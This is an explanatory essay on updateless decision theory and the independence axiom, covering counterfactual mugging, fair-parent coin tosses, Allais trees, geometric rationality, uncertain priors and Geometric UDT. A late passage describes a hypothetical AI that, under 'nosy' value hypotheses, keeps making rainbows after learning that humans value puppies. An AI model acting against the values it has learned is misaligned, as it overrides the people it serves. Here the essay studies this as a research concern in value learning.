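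We could instead let the bonus for paying vary. With a fair coin and an infallible Omega, a bonus equal to *R* is exactly right, since the agent then pays only when *R* is greater than *C*. If heads has weight *h* and Omega predicts either kind of agent correctly with probability *p*, the bonus has to be

(2*p* − 1) × *R* × *h*/(1 − *h*)

For a fair coin, a reward of $10,000 and an Omega that is right 90% of the time, the bonus is $8,000. Its formula contains the reward on heads, the prior weight of heads and the estimate of Omega's accuracy. The bonus equals the heads part of the comparison between the two policies, divided by the weight of tails. Updating on tails removed that part from the agent's calculation, and adding the bonus puts it back, labeled as a value.

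A critic can always find an updating agent that matches the updateless agent's choices in these cases, but only by putting the comparison of policies into the updating agent's utility function. This match doesn't show that paying Omega is rational. It also doesn't undermine Schwarz's practical advice, since pride and concern for others only have to work well enough in the situations people actually face.

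Moving the comparison into the utility function doesn't make it easier to carry out. MacAskill argues that FDT often fails to determine which predictions depend on the agent's decision. A predictor might rely only on the fact that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, without running anything like the agent's algorithm. Whether two machines run the same algorithm can also depend on interpretation. If a foreign calculator prints a minus sign wherever ours prints none, it might be computing the negative of each answer, or it might use the sign to mean "positive". An agent with the variable bonus would face the same questions, because it needs to know how much Omega's prediction depends on its policy to work out how much paying is worth.

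The size of the bonus also shows why we shouldn't assume that an updateless agent's utility function already includes it. That agent already counts the reward on heads when it evaluates policies. If it also got a bonus of *R* for paying on tails, the policy of paying would be worth 0.5*R* + 0.5(*R* − *C*), and the agent would pay up to twice the reward. A bonus for whatever policy was already best by the dollar payoffs would avoid this problem, but it would never change the agent's choice.

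## Whether an updateless agent has reason to maximise expected utility

The usual reason for ranking options by expected utility comes from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and independence is the axiom that makes the ranking depend on average utility. In December 2022 Scott Garrabrant argued in a LessWrong comment that this reason doesn't extend to updateless agents, and he called the whole concept of maximising expected utility a mistake. *On The Independence Axiom*, which Ihor Kendiukhov posted in March 2026, quotes the comment at length and builds on it.

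Garrabrant's argument has three steps:

1. Every argument for independence that he knows of assumes that an agent, once it has observed something, stops caring about the possible worlds where it would have observed something else.
2. Reflectively stable agents, which are agents that wouldn't choose to change how they decide, don't stop caring about those worlds.
3. So those arguments give reflectively stable agents no reason to accept independence.

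If he is right, scores for outcomes and weights on worlds may not be enough to specify what an updateless agent wants. We would also have to specify how the agent combines the scores from different worlds, since it might not average them.

### One treat and two children

A parent has one indivisible treat and two children, Mia and Noah. She wants to be fair, and she values any arrangement at *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is Mia's chance of getting the treat. Giving it outright to either child is worth 0, while tossing a fair coin is worth ½ × ½ = ¼, the highest possible value.

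No utility function on the two outcomes can represent a preference for a coin toss between them over either outcome for certain. The expected utility of the toss is an average of the two outcomes' utilities, so it can't be higher than both.

Her preferences also violate independence. She prefers a fair toss, worth ¼, to giving Noah the treat, worth 0. If each option is mixed half and half with giving Mia the treat, the first mixture gives Mia a ¾ chance, worth 3/16, and the second gives her a ½ chance, worth ¼. The preference reverses, although both options were mixed with the same alternative.

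Suppose she tosses the coin and Noah wins. If she updates, Mia's chance is now 0, so handing over the treat is worth nothing and another toss is worth ¼. She tosses again, and for the same reason she will want to toss again after every result. If each toss costs a fee worth 0.02 on her scale, each one seems worth buying. After 13 tosses she has spent 0.26, more than any arrangement was worth to her, and neither child has the treat. Critics of preferences like hers call this a money pump.

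A parent who keeps to the best policy evaluates her options differently:

| Policy | Mia's chance | Value before fees |
|---|---|---|
| Toss once and give the treat to the winner | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Toss again if Noah wins | 3/4 | 3/16 |
| Toss a second time whoever wins | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Tossing again only when Noah wins is unfair to him, and always tossing twice means paying an extra fee for nothing, so she gives Noah the treat.

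Both parents use the same formula to value arrangements, and both can buy another toss. The money-pump argument fails for the second parent because it assumes she compares "Noah gets it" with "toss again" as if the first toss had never happened. She still counts the branch where Mia would have won, so she gains nothing from a new toss.

### Independence in decision trees

Peter Hammond made the general version of this argument in a 1988 paper on decision trees. These are diagrams in which some branching points are choices, others are chance events, and the tips carry consequences. Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, reproduces a summary of its theorems that a language model wrote and Hammond approved. Two of the premises matter most here:

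- Consequentialism: if two trees make the same consequences achievable, acceptable behaviour leads to the same consequences in both, however differently the trees branch.
- Consistency: at any choice point, the agent does what it would do if the rest of the tree were a separate problem.

Hammond also requires the decision rule to cover every finite decision tree and always accept at least one option. Together these premises imply a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies independence. Adding continuity means the ranking must order options by expected utility.

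We can see how independence follows by comparing two decision trees for the parent. In one, she decides before tossing whether she would toss again if Noah won. In the other, she tosses first and decides only if Noah wins. She can achieve the same chances for Mia in both, so consequentialism requires the same choice. Consistency requires her choice after Noah wins to match the one she would make in a separate problem, where she has a treat and has not yet tossed. Her preference at the start must therefore match her preference in the separate problem, but at the start she wants to stop after one toss, while in the separate problem she wants to toss.

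The parent who keeps to her policy gives up consistency in Hammond's sense. *On The Independence Axiom* defines dynamic consistency and consequentialism differently, the first as carrying out one's plan and the second as considering only what is still possible. On those definitions, she is dynamically consistent and gives up consequentialism. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, but a reader of both works could easily mistake the difference in terminology for a disagreement about her.

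Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, discussed the same conflict for economists. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) adapts a tree from that article, based on a famous pair of choices by Maurice Allais. One of 100 tickets determines the prize:

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First problem, safe | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
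| First problem, risky | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| Second problem, safe | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Second problem, risky | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people choose the safe option in the first problem and the risky one in the second. No utility function over the prizes allows both choices, because the first requires 0.11 × *u*($1 million) to be greater than 0.10 × *u*($5 million) + 0.01 × *u*($0), and the second requires it to be smaller.

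In the tree version, the agent learns whether the ticket is one of the first 89 before she chooses. If it isn't, she faces the same options in both problems: $1 million for certain, or a 10/11 chance of $5 million. An agent who considers only what remains must make the same choice in both. If she takes the certain million, then in the second problem she ends up with a lottery she would have rejected at the start. An agent who keeps to her plan takes the million in the first problem and the gamble in the second. The only difference she can cite to justify this is what the other 89 tickets would have paid her.

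In a later version of his theory, presented in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, Hammond (2022) still considers every finite tree together with its continuation subtrees, the parts that remain after some of the tree has played out. An agent that judges a subtree by its place in the whole tree could presumably object to this version too.

### Keeping to a plan and keeping one's preferences

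*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* raises a dilemma for the tree argument about what the agent's ends are. If her ends include her attitudes to the gambles open to her when she acts, then the Allais agent who takes the certain million is getting what she wants at that moment, so she isn't failing to pursue her ends. If her ends include only outcomes, her behaviour may well be irrational, but she can avoid it by keeping to her plan. She doesn't have to adopt preferences that satisfy independence on either view.

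The fair-minded parent fits neither description exactly. She values a gamble for its own sake, but she values it as it stood before the toss, and she still does after the coin has landed.

That helps the parent against an objection that Johan Gustafsson makes to resolute choice and that Elliott Thornley raised under Kendiukhov's post. The objection is that an agent who sticks to a plan either acts against her present preferences, which looks irrational, or has changed her preferences, in which case she is no longer defending the original ones. Kendiukhov answered that an agent can have from the beginning a preference over the whole course of events, and never change it. The parent can say the same. But this doesn't help someone whose preferences do narrow when she learns the result, since she still needs a reason to carry out the plan.

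Such a person could foresee that she will want to toss again and plan around it, which decision theorists call sophisticated choice. *On The Independence Axiom* at first claimed that this also protects her from money pumps. Thornley pointed out that, on the usual definition, an agent falls victim to a pump if she knowingly pays for something she could have kept for free. The foresighted parent would pay a small sum to have someone take the coin away after one toss, while the updateless parent gets the same result without paying.

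Garrabrant's argument therefore answers a standard objection to preferences like the parent's, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to have them. The walker with the barometer satisfies independence, and updating changes none of her choices, so in problems like hers she can be reflectively stable while maximising expected utility in the ordinary way.

### Paying Omega doesn't violate independence

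One commenter in Garrabrant's thread thought counterfactual mugging was a counterexample to independence. Let P be paying $50, N not paying, and M receiving $1 million if you would have paid and nothing otherwise. An agent prefers N to P, yet it prefers an even mixture of P and M to an even mixture of N and M.

The commenter noticed that the value of M depends on the choice between P and N, and this is why the example fails. Independence requires the same added part in both mixtures. Here M stands for $1 million in one and for nothing in the other. Writing out all the combinations, with dollars as utilities, gives these expected values:

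| | $1 million on heads | Nothing on heads |
|---|---|---|
| Lose $50 on tails | $499,975 | −$25 |
| Lose nothing on tails | $500,000 | $0 |

The two lotteries in each column share their heads part, and in both columns the agent prefers to lose nothing on tails, as independence requires. But Omega doesn't offer a choice within a column. Refusing to pay saves $50 on tails and also removes the million on heads, so the agent must choose between expected values of $499,975 and $0. It can pay and still satisfy independence over whole lotteries.

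An updateless agent can't evaluate the tails branch in isolation. Hammond's trees don't cover this case, because in them the consequence at each tip stays the same whatever the agent would do elsewhere in the tree.

Kendiukhov's post describes updating on an observation as formally the same as the branch-by-branch evaluation in the independence axiom. The table shows that an agent can reject updating and keep the axiom. A reader made a similar objection, and Kendiukhov agreed that a UDT agent's preferences over policies could satisfy independence. He explained that his main target was the way economists and others apply the axiom to individual choices.

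### A couple who may move to California

Garrabrant gives an example of a real violation of the independence axiom. Alice and Bob want to settle somewhere for the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and since Bob's preference is stronger, they would choose Boston if these were the only options. But Bob has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, which he would like much more than either city. They decide to move to California if he gets the offer and to Atlanta if he doesn't, because Bob does so well in the 80% of cases where he gets it.

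Garrabrant gives no utilities, but these fit the story:

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bob | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

Suppose the couple rank lotteries by multiplying Alice's expected utility by Bob's. If California is not a possibility, Boston scores 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and Atlanta scores 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. With an 80% chance of California, Atlanta as the fallback gives Alice 0.6 and Bob 0.82, a product of 0.492, while Boston as the fallback gives them 0.5 and 0.88, a product of 0.44. Adding the same chance of California to both options reverses the couple's preference between the two cities.

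If the offer doesn't come and someone lets them pay a penny to switch to Boston, they refuse, though they would have paid it if California had never been possible. Garrabrant adds that if the offer disappears before they have thought about a fallback, they can still do what they would have decided had they considered it earlier.

He calls such preferences geometrically rational. The agent has several weighted utility functions with values between 0 and 1, and it ranks lotteries by the weighted geometric mean of their expected utilities. With two equally weighted functions, this is the square root of the product of the expected utilities, which gives the same ranking as the product. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser is the special case where one function has all the weight. The parent's preferences are also geometrically rational. If one of her functions is 1 when Mia gets the treat and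 the other is 1 when Noah does, the geometric mean is √(*p*(1 − *p*)).

A utility function for the couple would have to make the utility of Atlanta depend on how likely the offer had been, as well as on whether it came. A reader thought an ordinary utility function would work if it took account of whether the offer came, so that Atlanta was worth more after a failed application. With the utilities above, however, Atlanta is the better fallback only if the chance of an offer was greater than 2/9. If the chance was 10%, they should choose Boston.

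An outcome's description can also include the chances that preceded it. Thornley defends the Allais choices this way, arguing that getting nothing after a 99% chance of winning is more disappointing than getting nothing after a long shot, and so is a different outcome. Kendiukhov objects that if we can always add details to the outcomes, we can reconcile any behaviour with independence, and the axiom then rules nothing out. This objection has less force when the agent plainly cares about the added detail. Disappointment is a real event that an execution history can record, but it is harder to see what event in Atlanta would make the city better for the couple because of an earlier 80% chance.

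Other readers denied that the couple's rule was a preference. Harsanyi proved that a group whose choices satisfy the usual axioms, and respect its members' preferences, must maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. On this view, multiplying utilities is a way to settle disputes. Another objection was that Bob could compensate Alice for moving to Boston, which might leave both better off. Garrabrant replied that he had assumed no adequate compensation was possible, and asked why Bob should count as having preferences if the couple doesn't. He thinks a single person can reasonably treat competing wants the same way.

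Dai had earlier described a similar problem with two AIs, one of which wants to fill at least 60% of the universe with paperclips and the other at least 60% with staples. If they merged into an AI that maximised the sum of their utilities, it would pursue whichever goal was more likely to succeed, so the AI with the other goal would refuse to merge. A reader suggested that they hand their power over, toss a coin, and then build an ordinary maximiser with the winner's goal. The result is fair even though the new AI doesn't value fairness. The parent could do the same if, after the toss, she came to want the winner to have the treat.

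### What UDT's formula rules out

Garrabrant accepts that UDT as Dai wrote it maximises expected utility, but he uses "updateless agent" more broadly, for any mind that might pay in counterfactual mugging. He suggests that UDT could take a ranking of lotteries as input instead of a utility function. Each policy leads to a lottery, and the agent would pick the policy whose lottery it ranks highest, even if the ranking violated independence.

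In Dai's formula, U can express preferences that aren't a sum of separate values for each world. Suppose the two results of the parent's coin toss are listed as separate world-programs, each with weight ½, and U is the total weight of the worlds where Mia gets the treat multiplied by the total weight of those where Noah does. Tossing once and keeping to the result gives a vector with utility ¼, while giving the treat outright to either child gives one with utility 0. If the mathematical intuition M assigns probability 1 to a single vector for each policy, the policy's expected utility is the U of that vector. The fair-minded parent is then a UDT1.1 agent that maximises expected utility, even though she violates independence over lotteries between the two children.

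When M is certain in this way and different policies lead to different vectors, for any ranking of policies, some U will produce it, so maximising expected utility doesn't restrict how the agent ranks policies. It becomes a restriction only when M is uncertain. For instance, if the parent decided by a distant digit of π instead of a coin, U couldn't compare the two results, and she would have to average over them.

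Dai called the use of expected utility under this uncertainty a placeholder, and in a comment on Kendiukhov's post he wrote that, as far as he knew, the problem was still open. He also recalled that UDT came partly from asking what happens without the independence axiom. In 2009 he pointed out that uncertainty about one's own location in the world violates the axiom, and Nesov extended the point to other kinds of uncertainty. Dai wrote up UDT two months later.

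### An agent that makes one decision

Nesov reaches a conclusion close to Garrabrant's by a different argument. Coherence is a relation between decisions, so an agent can be coherent or incoherent only if it might decide in several situations. An ordinary agent makes many choices, and they fit together as the axioms require only if its preferences have the form of expected utility. An updateless agent makes one choice, of a policy, in a single situation, so it has no other decision for that choice to fit with.

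Suppose all we know about a parent is that she chose to toss a fair coin and keep to the result. Her choice could be explained by a preference for *p*(1 − *p*), or by a utility function that gives both outcomes the same value, with the toss used to break the tie. To tell these apart, we would have to see what she does when a fair toss is unavailable or costs a little extra.

Nesov objects to asking what an updateless agent would choose if somebody ruled out most of its policies just before it decided, because the question imagines the agent updating on the news about its options, which it doesn't do. Another participant in the discussion added that the agent's prior is fixed too. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms concern preferences between lotteries with many different probabilities, but this agent only chooses which outcomes to attach to the probabilities it already has.

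Nesov also suggests that an updateless agent might have acquired its utility function when it still updated. An agent that updates has to make many decisions coherently, which gives it reason to maximise expected utility. It may then adopt UDT for stability and keep its utility function. After the change it makes only one decision, so its original reason for ranking options by expected utility no longer applies.

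He considers expected utility no more of a mistake than updatelessness. He thinks expected utility theory relies on updating without justifying it, while updatelessness has no concept of coherence. In his view, any decision theory should include coherence of some kind, perhaps different from expected utility. A programmer has a practical reason to agree that coherence matters. To give the same goal to agents with different priors, she needs to know how that goal ranks policies that no single agent will compare.

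### Arguments that don't begin with updating

Garrabrant's first step is a claim about every argument he knows, so a single argument for expected utility that doesn't assume updating would show that the claim doesn't hold for all arguments. One candidate is Benja Fallenstein's *Why you must maximize expected utility*, which has a perfect reasoner choose once among complete lookup tables. Kendiukhov grants that independence is almost trivial in that setting. But the setting doesn't guarantee independence, because the parent can also choose once among complete plans and rank them by *p*(1 − *p*).

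Fallenstein supports the axiom with a comparison to experiments. If one result would make a plan more attractive to you, and the other result would make it no less attractive, you should find it more attractive already. The parent's plan to toss again if Noah wins seems to meet this condition, since another toss looks better to an updating parent after Noah wins, and the plan changes nothing if Mia wins. The updateless parent will reply that another toss doesn't look better to her after Noah wins. Fallenstein's comparison therefore depends on evaluating the plan after the result in the way Garrabrant describes.

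A commenter on Kendiukhov's post argued that independence only requires treating a lottery inside another lottery as equivalent to the single lottery found by multiplying out the chances. The parent accepts that equivalence, since she adds ½ and ¼ to get Mia's overall chance of ¾ when she considers tossing again if Noah wins. She violates independence because of how she values that chance.

Other critics of arguments from axioms aren't concerned with updatelessness. Meacham and Weisberg deny that representation theorems, such as Savage's, can justify maximising expected utility. Easwaran shares their dissatisfaction, and instead starts with probabilities and utilities and asks which preferences they require. He uses a restricted principle of dominance and rules about when an agent should be indifferent. He combines these through the principle that if an agent ought to prefer A to B and be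 indifferent between B and C, it ought to prefer A to C.

Consider three bets on a fair coin, with payoffs in utility:

| Bet | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 5 |

A is better than B however the coin lands. C is B with the payoffs swapped, which shouldn't matter if both sides are equally likely. So A is better than C, even though C pays more on tails. If the agent is also indifferent to moving one unit of utility from heads to tails, it must maximise expected utility for bets on this coin. Every bet is then as good as getting its average payoff for certain, so B is as good as a certain 4.

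This reasoning doesn't require the agent to learn how the coin landed or to stop caring about a branch, so an updateless agent could use it to rank whole policies. Easwaran's approach is therefore an exception to Garrabrant's first step. But an agent that cares how the branches relate to each other will reject the rule about moving units, just as it rejected independence. Easwaran presents his method as one that can use different assumptions, including some that accommodate the Allais choices, and he doesn't claim to have refuted the orthodox view.

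*On The Independence Axiom* recounts a further argument, from 2009, in which Armstrong showed that an agent facing many independent bets of limited variance should end up close to maximising expected utility, even without the independence axiom, as long as it isn't fond of risk. For example, a bet that wins 3 or loses 1 with equal chances has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. For 10,000 such bets, the average total is 10,000 and the standard deviation is only 200, so almost any reasonable way of evaluating the total will favour accepting them all. The argument fits an updateless agent well because it chooses a policy for all the bets at once.

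Easwaran objects that a finite series of bets never makes the total certain. One still needs a principle to explain why a very likely good total is better than a slim chance of the best possible one, and that principle looks much like expected utility. Armstrong's result also requires that the gains and losses can be added together.

### What the policy should optimise

Kendiukhov is most interested in cases where gains multiply. For example, a player's stake might grow by 50% on heads and shrink by 40% on tails. If she bets all her money every round, her expected wealth grows by 5% a round. But a win and a loss multiply her money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so over a long game she will almost certainly lose about 5% a round. If she bets a quarter of her money each time, a win and a loss multiply it by 1.125 × 0.9 = 1.0125, a gain of about 0.6% a round.

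UDT recommends betting everything if utility equals money, and betting a quarter if utility equals the logarithm of money. Kendiukhov objects that UDT has an agent optimise over policies without specifying what to optimise. He would fill the gap with ergodicity economics, developed by Ole Peters and others, in which an agent maximises the long-run growth rate of its wealth. The function it uses then depends on how wealth changes in its environment, and is the logarithm of wealth where gains multiply and wealth itself where they add.

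Readers disputed whether such an agent violates independence at all. In the multiplying game, it does exactly what an expected-utility maximiser with logarithmic utility would do. Kendiukhov replied that the two differ when gains add, because the growth-rate agent becomes risk-neutral while the log-utility maximiser remains cautious. One reader answered that the two behave almost identically when additive bets are small compared with the agent's wealth, and that when the bets are large, the log-utility maximiser seems to protect its long-run growth better.

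Another reader asked about someone who has $1 and wants to buy something that costs $2. Suppose she can play only two rounds. Betting everything gives her a one-in-four chance of reaching $2.25, while betting a quarter of her money can't take her past $1.27. She should bet everything, even though that policy has the worse long-run growth rate. Someone saving for old age faces the same rules, so an agent that knew only the rules could not tell which policy was best for either of them.

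## Agents that are unsure of their values or their prior

So far, every agent has started with a definite prior and utility function, but few people could write down their own. Uncertainty about the prior is awkward for the wide reading, which treats the weights on possible worlds as part of the agent's goal. If so, it isn't clear what a prior could be wrong about, or whether an agent that revises its prior is learning something or swapping one goal for another.

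### Paying for a digit of π

Demski's *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2024) describes an agent that has already paid Omega $100 after a coin landed tails. A week later, Omega asks for another $100 on the same toss and explains that it will ask every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000 for every week it would have paid on tails.

By the prior, each payment is still worth $4,950, so a UDT agent pays in the hundredth week for the same reason as in the first. After two years it has paid $10,400 because it would have received $1,040,000 if the coin had landed heads. For readers who would still pay, Demski replaces the coin with a binary digit of π. An agent that has calculated the digit knows that the other value was never possible, but it still pays every week if it is updateless about its calculations as well as its observations.

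This agent is a problem for the definition of a goal as whatever directs choice and can't be corrected by observation or calculation. A calculation can correct the estimate of one-half for the digit, so the estimate should be part of the agent's reasoning rather than its goal. But this agent has done the calculation and still acts on the one-half, exactly as it acts on its weight for a coin. Its behaviour is consistent both with failing to use arithmetic it knows and with caring about a mathematically impossible world.

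Some readers didn't share Demski's unease. One thought the repetition added nothing, since Omega could just as well come once and ask for a recurring payment. Dai was also content for UDT to keep paying. Another reader would pay forever if Omega used a coin but never if it used a digit of π, because a universe with a different digit would contradict other things we know. Demski later admitted that the example mostly persuades people who already have the intuition.

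### Lizard World

His other example works without repetition. An agent's prior gives it even odds of being on Earth or in Lizard World, whose inhabitants value updating for its own sake. They reward anyone whose policy is to refuse Omega on Earth. If the reward is *L* dollars, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth 0.5 × *L*. The agent therefore refuses whenever *L* is above 4,950, even though it can see that it is on Earth. If Lizard World has a prior probability of 1%, a reward of about $490,000 is enough to make the agent refuse.

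An agent that has to learn about an unfamiliar world needs a broad prior, which will contain many worlds like this one. The standard claim that UDT pays in counterfactual mugging assumes that none of these worlds outweighs Omega's offer. One reader suggested that worlds with the opposite reward might cancel them out. Demski agreed that he had overstated the problem but doubted that everything would cancel.

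Dai replied that updating agents have the same trouble. A Bayesian might never eat apples because it started out nearly certain that a god would reward it after death for abstaining. A reasonable prior would give little weight to such gods or to the lizards. In Dai's view, working out what makes a prior reasonable is a task for philosophy, and the examples don't show that UDT has a special difficulty with learning.

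Demski thought UDT was worse off. The apple god can influence a Bayesian only as long as the hypothesis fits the evidence. An updateless agent uses only the prior weight of Lizard World, so no amount of evidence that the agent lives on Earth reduces the lizards' influence. Dai could accept this and still insist that the solution is a better prior. But the designer of an updateless agent would then have to get the prior right at the start, while the designer of a Bayesian could rely on evidence to correct many errors in the prior.

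### Finding out which prior is right

Demski's case for revising a prior begins with designers who know the correct utility function and have a working UDT program, but must still choose its prior. They would like to use their own, but they can't state it exactly and have only narrowed it down to two candidates, P₁ and P₂. Using P₂ would be catastrophic if P₁ is the right one. The AI will be able to work out which candidate is right, and the designers surely want it to act on the answer. Demski argues that people are in the same position, still finding out which prior they endorse, and so shouldn't commit permanently to their current guess.

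If an agent's goal is to follow the best policy according to P₂, switching to P₁ changes its goal. If its goal is to follow the best policy according to whichever prior is right, switching means it has learned something about what that goal requires. Under the second description, a prior can be mistaken, but only if there is a standard that doesn't come from the agent's present weights. Demski accepts that he needs such a standard and, for a coin, suggests asking whether the toss fits naturally into a sequence of tosses that come out heads about half the time, with no other pattern the agent could exploit.

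A designer can't write the second goal into UDT simply by giving each candidate a weight of one-half. For any policy *f*,

½ EU₁(*f*) + ½ EU₂(*f*)

is just the expected utility of *f* under the average of P₁ and P₂, so the agent has one fixed prior again. It may still respond to evidence about which candidate is right, as Dai's urn agent responded to the balls. Whether it does depends on what each candidate implies about the worlds where the other is right, which is easier to see when the uncertainty is about values.

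### Whether cows have feelings

An agent might give even odds to cows having feelings and expect to find out whether they do. It thinks eating cows is wrong if they have feelings and a harmless pleasure if they don't. Its best policy is to wait for the answer and eat beef only if cows feel nothing. The agent can follow this policy without updating, using the evidence just as the walker used her barometer.

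Some hypotheses about an agent's values assign value to what happens in every world, including worlds where the hypothesis is false. Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) calls these hypotheses "nosy neighbors", a name he credits to a researcher who writes as Diffractor. For example, a participant in an online discussion of UDT and value learning described someone who is grateful to learn that cows have feelings, but who says eating them would have been wrong even if they had turned out to feel nothing.

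An updateless agent might give half the weight to the nosy hypothesis that eating cows is wrong everywhere, and half to the hypothesis that eating them is good everywhere. The agent then learns that cows have no feelings, which by its own account makes the first hypothesis false. An ordinary Bayesian would drop that hypothesis, but the updateless agent still gives it half the weight, and under that hypothesis every cow eaten in this world is still a loss. If the loss is larger than the pleasure of the meal, the agent won't eat beef, whatever it finds out.

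The participant who described the attitude thought it irrational. He contrasted it with the sensible, similar-sounding remark that eating cows would still be wrong if a faulty computer told us they had no feelings. In that case the cows do have feelings, so the agent needs only two ordinary worlds and some unreliable evidence. Someone else replied that nosy values aren't obviously a mistake, because a person looking at a mathematical universe whose inhabitants had decided that torture was good might well hope for a cosmic ray to reverse their preferences.

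Demski works out the consequences for an AI that is unsure whether humans value rainbows or puppies. The two hypotheses are equally likely, and the AI will learn the answer within seconds. Filling a universe with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. The second figure is lower because puppies are harder to make.

| Policy | Each hypothesis values only its own world | Both hypotheses are nosy |
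|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make whichever humans value | 95 | 95 |
| Make whichever humans don't value | 0 | 95 |

In the middle column, the AI does best by finding out what humans value and providing it. In the last column, it makes rainbows even after learning that humans value puppies.

If *r* and *p* are the values of the rainbows and puppies in a world, nosy hypotheses give both worlds the same scoring function, ½*r* + ½*p*. Rainbows then score 50 and puppies 45 in either world, so the AI makes rainbows in both. The hypotheses needn't be completely nosy for this to happen. If the rainbow hypothesis values rainbows in the puppy world at a fraction *n* of their value in the rainbow world, the AI makes rainbows in the puppy world when 100*n* is greater than 90. If rainbows were worth 10,000 in the rainbow world, *n* would only have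 to exceed 0.009.

A designer might try to exclude nosy hypotheses, but Demski thinks human values may actually be nosy. A designer could also let them in by accident, because mathematical truths are the same in every world and include a good description of the rainbow world. A utility function that assigns value to certain mathematical patterns, as Kosoy's glider agent does, will therefore often depend on what happens in worlds other than the real one.

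A reader objected that making rainbows everywhere is the right answer in the last column, because if neither hypothesis depends on which world is real, there is no point in finding out, and rainbows are easier to make. Demski replied that this is right if an even mixture of rainbows and puppies is the best description of what humans want. But if humans want only one of them and don't yet know which, the AI risks an avoidable disaster. The reader wasn't convinced and answered that the calculation already included that uncertainty. The dispute resembles the one over world weights, because the one-half could be part of what humans want or a belief about what they want. The AI has failed to learn something it should have only if the one-half is a belief.

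### Possibilities the agent never considered

A prior may also omit a possibility. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, a 2023 LessWrong essay, Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and Sylvester Kollin ask what an updateless agent should do when it thinks of a possibility it had never conceived of. A closed-minded agent keeps to its old policy. An open-minded agent works out what prior it should have started with, given everything it can now conceive of. It then considers the policies consistent with what it has already done and follows the one that looks best by that prior.

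The example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each can swerve or dare the other to. The player's opponent has predicted her policy. She gets 0 if only the opponent swerves, −1 if only she does, and −10 if they crash. She reasons that if she commits to daring whatever happens, the opponent will foresee this and swerve. But the opponent dares. She now considers for the first time that some opponents may be crazy and dare whatever her policy is.

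If she should have given crazy opponents a probability of *p* from the start, a policy of daring is worth −10*p*. A policy of swerving when the opponent dares is worth −1, because even a normal opponent will dare against that policy. She should swerve if *p* is above 1/10. If she sets *p* at one-half, on the principle that unfamiliar possibilities should get equal probabilities, daring is worth −5 and she swerves. She uses the probability she should have had before seeing the opponent dare, so she is not updating. An agent that updated would treat the daring as evidence that the opponent is crazy.

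An open-minded player can be exploited. A normal opponent who foresees this can dare on purpose, to make her think of crazy opponents and swerve. She then gets −1 from an opponent who would have swerved if she had been closed-minded. No rule can always protect her from such tricks and also give her the best policy by her revised prior. Macé and colleagues prefer the best policy, because a closed-minded player crashes into every crazy opponent she meets.

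On the wide reading, the player has added a world to the list that helps to define her goal. She would say that she has corrected an omission. That is fair as long as her principles for setting priors stay the same, because they already implied how much weight a crazy opponent should get. If she changes those principles, she can call this a correction only by appealing to some further standard. Macé and colleagues want agents to be able to revise the principles too, and they leave open whether agents should be open-minded about their values. One of the three later explained that they meant agents to revise their priors either on noticing new possibilities or through philosophical reflection, which is close to what Dai recommends.

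### Bargaining between hypotheses

Open-mindedness doesn't solve the problem of π, because the agent there knew about both values of the digit from the beginning. Demski considered an agent that updates after a delay. Each week it acts on everything it had observed up to some earlier date, and that date keeps moving forward. It would pay Omega for a while and then stop. He used this delayed updating mainly to show how easily a UDT agent can refuse to learn, and didn't claim that rationality requires it. He considered the objection that such an agent would want to make itself updateless, and answered that he knew of no proof that a UDT agent would never want to change itself.

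Another approach, which he credits to Garrabrant and Diffractor, treats the different possibilities as parties to a bargain. As an illustration, Omega will come five times on a single toss to an agent with $500. The agent maximises the product of its final wealth on heads and its final wealth on tails:

| Times the agent pays | Wealth on heads | Wealth on tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
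| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

An agent that averages the two amounts pays all five times, while one that maximises their product pays twice, because further payments would take too much from the tails side.

*Geometric UDT* turns this into a general rule. The designer divides the prior into hypotheses and uses what an updating agent would do as the fallback. A policy's gain on a hypothesis is its expected utility minus the fallback's, both calculated as if that hypothesis were true. The agent then picks the policy with the largest product of gains across the hypotheses. This is the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed for two people dividing the benefits of an agreement.

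Take two equally likely hypotheses and two policies that improve on the fallback:

| Policy | Gain on hypothesis 1 | Gain on hypothesis 2 | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 4.5 | 8 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Ordinary UDT chooses A, while Geometric UDT chooses B. Demski suggests raising each gain to the power of its hypothesis's probability, so that the result depends less on how the designer divides up the prior. With this change, Geometric UDT would choose A if hypothesis 1 had a probability above about 53%.

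Geometric UDT still maximises expected utility, unlike Garrabrant's geometric rationality, but for a different prior. B has a higher expected gain than A for any prior that gives hypothesis 1 a weight below 2/7. If the agent can randomise, the product of the gains is largest when it follows A with probability 0.45, which gives gains of 5.25 and 2.1. That mixture maximises expected utility when hypothesis 1 has a weight of exactly 2/7. Demski distinguishes this "fair" prior from the "honest" one, which gave each hypothesis a weight of one-half. The weight of 2/7 comes from the available gains rather than the agent's beliefs, and would change if those gains did.

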